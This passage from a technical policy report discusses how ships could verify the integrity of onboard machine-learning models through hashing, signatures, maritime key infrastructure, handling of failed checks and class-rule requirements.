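To check a model, the equipment reads its files, computes their hashes and verifies a signature. Only the reading and hashing take longer for a larger model. Gan and Ghodsi timed the hashing on a workstation with a 64-core AMD Threadripper processor. Their largest model, the language model GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion weights and takes up 8,623 megabytes. Hashing it took 26 seconds with the slowest hash method, or about 332 megabytes a second. The extra cores helped little because ordinary hashing works through a file in order.

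*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* gives a rough estimate of "several minutes" for a 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor. That fits the same rate, at which 100 gigabytes would take about five minutes.

Neither paper covers a ship's computer. The last column below assumes one that hashes at a tenth of the workstation's speed.

| Model | Size | Time at 332 MB per second | Time at a tenth of that speed |
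|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel detector, one byte per weight | 42 MB | 0.13 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| Vessel detector, full precision | 167 MB | 0.5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| ResNet152, a larger relative of ResNet50 | 270 MB | 0.8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| GPT2-XL | 8,623 MB | 26 seconds | 4 minutes 20 seconds |
| A 100-gigabyte model | 100,000 MB | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |

Reading from a slow disk would add to these times, but hashing a small detector would still take only seconds. Memory is not an obstacle either, since hashing on the ordinary processor needed only 2 megabytes beyond the model itself.

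Gan and Ghodsi's much faster method needs an NVIDIA graphics processor, such as the RTX A6000 workstation card they used. That could matter for a ship with a large language model on board, but the vessel detector doesn't need the faster method.

The timing of the check matters more than its speed. The GPU paper warns that an attacker could alter a model after the main processor has checked it and before the graphics processor runs it. The equipment should therefore hash the data as it loads the model, instead of checking the file on disk beforehand. It can also repeat the check while running. On the slow computer in the table, a five-second check every hour would take about 0.14% of the processor's time.

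### Checking without a connection

Equipment can check a signature without an internet connection if it already holds a trusted issuer's public key. The supplier's package can contain everything else: the model, the manifest, the signature and the supplier's certificate.

*An outline of an international public key infrastructure for the maritime sector* (Rødseth, 2024) describes how ships could manage such keys. A public key infrastructure is the system of issuers, certificates and cancellation lists that lets strangers check each other's keys. Rødseth proposes three layers, in which IMO would sign a certificate for each flag state, each flag state would sign certificates for its ships, and the ships would sign their own messages. IMO would issue only about 180 certificates, so very strict security would be practical.

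The design is for messages such as position reports and warnings, some of which would travel by short-range radio that works without the internet. A ship would store certificates before it sailed. If it stored only IMO's certificate, every new contact would have to send it two more. If it stored those of all the flag states, each new contact would send one. It could also store the certificates of every ship and traffic centre, about 200,000 in all. At 600 bytes each, the flag states' certificates would take up about 108 kilobytes and the full set about 120 megabytes.

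That choice depends on radio bandwidth, which hardly matters for models because a few certificates add almost nothing to a 42-megabyte file. Who issues the certificates matters more. Rødseth lets the system's administrators decide whether commercial companies may join. For models, the classification society would be a natural issuer, since it already certifies the supplier's system and its surveyor could witness the installation of the society's public key. If the owner later moved the ship to another society, the new society would have to install its own key and approve the models already on board.

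Rødseth also considers how to protect private keys on ships, where crews change and service engineers visit. He recommends a smart card or sealed device that signs internally, so that nobody can copy the key and the crew would notice if the device disappeared. A ship doesn't need a private key to check a model, but it could use one to sign a report of the models it is running. The public keys on board also need protection, even though they aren't secret, because anyone who replaced them could make the ship accept any model.

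He prefers a dedicated signature box that connects to both the office network and the protected network for the ship's equipment. A similar box could check an incoming model before it reached the steering system.

### Clocks and expired certificates

A certificate has a start date and an end date, so the equipment needs the correct time to check it. If the clock's battery dies, it may restart at a date before the certificate begins, and the equipment would reject a good model. An attacker could also turn the clock back to make an expired certificate look valid. Satellite navigation supplies the time, but Rødseth points out that people can fake its signals.

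The equipment can avoid most of these problems by checking the certificate only at installation, when a technician can confirm the time. It then stores the approved hashes in protected memory. At every later start, it only compares hashes, which requires no clock, certificate or connection.

This also stops an expired certificate from disabling a working ship. Expiry should prevent the supplier from signing new models with an old key, but it is no reason to reject a model that the supplier signed properly ten years earlier. A technician who reinstalls the old model therefore needs independent evidence of when the supplier signed it, such as a dated signature from the classification society.

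The equipment should also reject old releases with known faults, even if their signatures are valid. A simple method is to number the releases and reject any with a lower number than the current one. But IACS requires that a ship can return to the previous version after a failed update, so the equipment would still have to accept one earlier approved release.

### Lost keys, stolen keys and withdrawn models

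A supplier that loses its private key can't sign updates with it, but the models it has already signed remain valid. The supplier can get a certificate for a new key from the same issuer, and ships configured to accept that issuer's certificates will accept the new key. If the ships were configured with only the supplier's bare public key, somebody would have to install the new one on each ship.

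Theft of a signing key is more serious. The issuer can cancel the stolen key's certificate, but a ship that receives cancellation lists once a month could accept a forged model until the next list arrives. The thief could also backdate the forgery. A second signature from the classification society protects an offline ship better than cancellation does, because the thief would need both keys.

To withdraw a single bad model, the society could publish a signed list of withdrawn hashes. Cancelling the supplier's key would also cast doubt on its good models. At 32 bytes per hash, a list of 10,000 models would take up 320 kilobytes, small enough for a slow satellite link or a technician's memory stick. Each list would need a number so that nobody could pass off an old one as current.

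The list should also include instructions for the crew, such as replacing the model at the next port or disconnecting it immediately. It should not switch models off automatically, because anyone who stole the key for the list could then disable equipment across a whole fleet.

### When the supplier closes

A supplier may go out of business or drop a product long before the ship is scrapped. The supplier's models would still pass their checks, because the ship already holds the hashes and keys. But nobody could correct a fault unless the society authorised another company to sign updates.

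That company would need the original weights, training images, settings and conversion software. The supplier would have to deposit these with a third party while it was still in business, and the purchase contract could require this. Without a deposit, the owner could keep the last approved model or buy a different product.

### Signatures that outlast their mathematics

Most current signatures rely on RSA or elliptic curves. A powerful enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one and sign anything in the supplier's name. Campbell (2026), in *AI Supply Chain Security*, calls this threat "harvest-now, forge-later", meaning that attackers collect signed models today and forge signatures once they have such a computer. They would need only the supplier's public key, though, which is already public.

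Campbell recommends ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant signature method. For records that must last a long time, he also points to SLH-DSA, a more conservative method based on hashes. During the transition, suppliers could use a hybrid signature, which combines an old method with a new one. The US standards agency NIST has standardised ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, but Campbell has yet to test his wider framework in practice.

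The new signatures are larger. A mid-strength ML-DSA signature is 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve one. The extra size makes no practical difference to a model, but it would be a burden on Rødseth's radio messages. A certificate contains a public key as well as a signature, so it would grow to more than 5 kilobytes. The full set of 200,000 would take up over a gigabyte.

Old equipment is a harder problem because the manufacturer may have built elliptic-curve signature checking into a chip that nobody can update. The ship then has to keep using that method until somebody replaces the chip. A rule should therefore require that an authorised technician be able to replace the equipment's checking software and trusted keys.

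Hashes should stay reliable much longer than signatures. No known practical method, even with a quantum computer, can produce a different file with the same SHA-256 hash. If the society kept its approval records safe, a hash from 2026 could still identify the detector in 2050, even if the signature beside it could no longer be trusted.

### When a check fails at sea

A ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 460 metres in a minute. If a safety check made its steering function stop to reload a model in a narrow channel, the interruption could cause a collision.

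If a new model fails during an update, the equipment can keep the approved one. If a model fails at start-up, the equipment can load a second approved copy. In port, the crew would also have time to call the supplier.

A failure during steering needs more care. The model in memory may be fine if the fault is only in the copy on disk. If the model in memory has changed, the system should raise an alarm, switch to a running backup if it has one, and hand over to an officer. It should keep the detector connected until somebody has control, unless the detector is giving obviously dangerous commands.

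Bureau Veritas's machine-learning guidance describes three states that would suit a failed check, although it wrote them for faults and bad weather. In a *degraded state*, the system can continue with reduced abilities. The sample instructions are to notify the operators, switch to a simpler model and slow the ship. In a *fall-back state*, the outputs are no longer reliable, so the ship switches to manual control. If these measures fail, the system enters a *contingency state*, with alarms, an emergency shutdown and an alert to the remote operations centre. A failed check with a good backup would fit the degraded state, and the loss of both copies would fit the fall-back state.

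IACS already applies a similar principle to remote control. For systems in categories II and III, the crew must have local or manual means to make up for any loss of the remote controls. An equivalent duty when a model fails its checks would be easy to justify. A ship without a crew would need more backup equipment, or a safe way to slow down and stop.

An attacker could shut the detector down by damaging both copies. The crew would at least know that it had stopped, which is safer than letting an altered model steer. Worn disks may well cause more failed checks than attackers do, so the equipment should log every failure. IACS requires suppliers to document software rollbacks and find their root cause, and the same procedure could cover failed checks.

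### An illustrative requirement for steering

The following requirement is the author's construction, and no classification society has proposed it. It assumes that the ResNet50 detector feeds the steering control, that the two together are in category III, and that E22 applies to them:

> The system shall run only model releases that the supplier has signed and the classification society has countersigned. The release record shall list the hash of every file that affects the model's behaviour and of every earlier model the supplier built it from. The system shall check the release without an outside connection. A failed check shall not stop the crew from steering.

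| Stage | Evidence due | Who supplies it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design approval | Source and hash of ResNet50; training data; conversion method; plans for keys, failed checks and the supplier's closure | Supplier | Society approves it with the system description |
| Factory acceptance test | Signed hashes of the converted model; test results on the ship's hardware; a repeat of the conversion | Supplier | Surveyor witnesses the tests and the society countersigns the release |
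| Installation | Hashes of the installed and backup copies; a test of manual takeover | Shipyard, with the supplier | Surveyor compares the hashes with the factory record |
| Update | New release record; impact analysis; tests for new faults; proof that the previous release still works | Supplier, through the shipowner | Society countersigns before installation |
| Annual survey | Current hashes; log of failed checks; latest withdrawal list; record of changes | Shipowner | Surveyor compares them with the approved records |

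At design approval, the supplier would have to state where it obtained the ResNet50 file, record the file's hash and explain how it examined the model. The society could reject the model if the explanation was weak. The supplier would not need a signature from the model's publisher, because many good models have none.

The factory test should include some deliberate faults. The supplier could change one byte of the weights, try to load a withdrawn release and set the clock back ten years. The surveyor would check whether the equipment rejected the altered weights and the withdrawn release, and whether it still started the approved model with the clock wrong.

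On board, the surveyor should read the files with a separate device where possible. An attacker who controlled the steering computer could make it display the approved hash while running a different model.

Most of this fits into the approvals, witnessed tests and annual surveys that E22 already requires. ABS's *Regulatory News, No. 14/2023* (2023) explains that the ship's cybersecurity test procedure must also cover annual surveys, so the hash comparison could be added to it.

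Updates would change most, because the society would have to approve every new steering model, whatever the supplier's impact analysis concluded. IACS prohibits wireless data links in category III systems unless the society has specifically considered an engineering analysis, so a technician would probably have to transfer the model from the computer that received it. While an urgent correction was awaiting approval, the crew could disconnect the detector and steer without it.

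### Lighter demands for categories II and I

E22 makes little distinction between categories II and III in its paperwork, and both need the same witnessed tests. The clause could be more lenient with category II, where a failure leads to danger less quickly:

| Demand | Category III | Category II | Category I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and origin | Society approves the record | Society approves the record | Supplier keeps the record and shows it on request |
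| Signatures | Supplier and society | Supplier | Optional |
| Repeat of the conversion | Surveyor watches it | Supplier does it and keeps the result | Not required |
| Updates | Society approves each release | Society agrees test limits in advance and reviews the results each year | Supplier informs the owner |
| Failed check | Backup model, then manual control | Alarm and last approved model | Warning to the user |
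| Annual survey | Surveyor compares every model | Surveyor compares a sample | Not required |

The supplier of a category II engine alarm could retrain its model without waiting for the society, provided the retrained model still passed the agreed tests. A category I model that predicts when to order spare parts would need little more than a record.

Officers could come to rely on a detector that only draws boxes on a screen, so the society should find out how the crew will use the display before accepting the detector as category I.

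### Where the clause could sit

A class rule would give the clause the strongest enforcement, because the society can refuse to certify the system. It can also take effect fairly quickly once the text is ready. IACS completed its revision of E22 in June 2023, about a year before the Polish Register of Shipping applied it. A society can act alone, but it may not revise its rules often. Bureau Veritas' *Main Changes NR675 Ships Equipped with Smart Systems* (2026) compares the July 2026 edition of one rule book with the previous one, published two and a half years earlier in January 2024.

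The weakness of a class rule is that, like E22, it would probably apply only to newly ordered ships and exclude statutory navigation equipment. If ships last 25 years and owners replace them at a steady rate, it would cover only about a fifth of the fleet after five years.

A type-approval condition would apply to the product rather than the ship, so it could also cover new equipment installed on old ships. ABS's certificate for a Kongsberg system already includes a condition about later changes to the system. But type approval covers a design, so somebody still has to check the files on each ship. For navigation equipment, a common international condition would depend on IMO, and the European Commission's proposed timetable runs to 2028.

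A recognised standard could set out the technical details for many industries. It has no force until a rule or contract refers to it, and standards can take years to write, as the joint aviation standard on machine learning has. But IACS's *UR E27* (2023) is a useful precedent, because it lets classification societies accept IEC 61162-460 for the security of navigation and radio systems. If the IEC standard included model checks, they could apply to equipment that E22 excludes.

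| Place | Speed | Reach | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class rule | About a year from the finished IACS text to application | Mainly new ships, without statutory navigation equipment | Strong, through certificates and surveys |
| Type-approval condition | Potentially quick for one society, 2028 or later through IMO | New products on ships of any age | Strong for the design, weak for files on board |
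| Recognised standard | Often several years | Potentially many industries and countries | None until a rule or contract refers to it |

The best arrangement would have a classification society start with conditions on new type approvals while IACS writes the duty into E22 and a standards body settles the file formats and signature methods. IACS's *UR E26* (2023), the rule on the cybersecurity of whole ships, takes its system categories from E22, so both could use the same grading.

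### What it might cost

There is very little evidence on cost. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 111th session of the International Maritime Organization* (2026) predicts that standards for AI in navigation equipment will add no significant costs for the industry, but it gives no figures. The proposal also doesn't specifically require signatures or records of origin. A checklist attached to the same draft answers "yes" to whether the proposal could compromise or delay certification and similar work by authorities and classification societies.

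Hashing and storage would cost little, so most of the expense would be staff time. If comparing hashes added half an hour to each annual survey, the checks would take 12.5 hours per ship over 25 years. Approving updates could take much longer. A supplier that retrained its detector four times a year would need 100 approvals in that time, although each could cover every ship with the same equipment. If approvals were slow or expensive, the supplier might retrain less often, and ships would sail for longer with weaknesses the supplier already knew how to fix.
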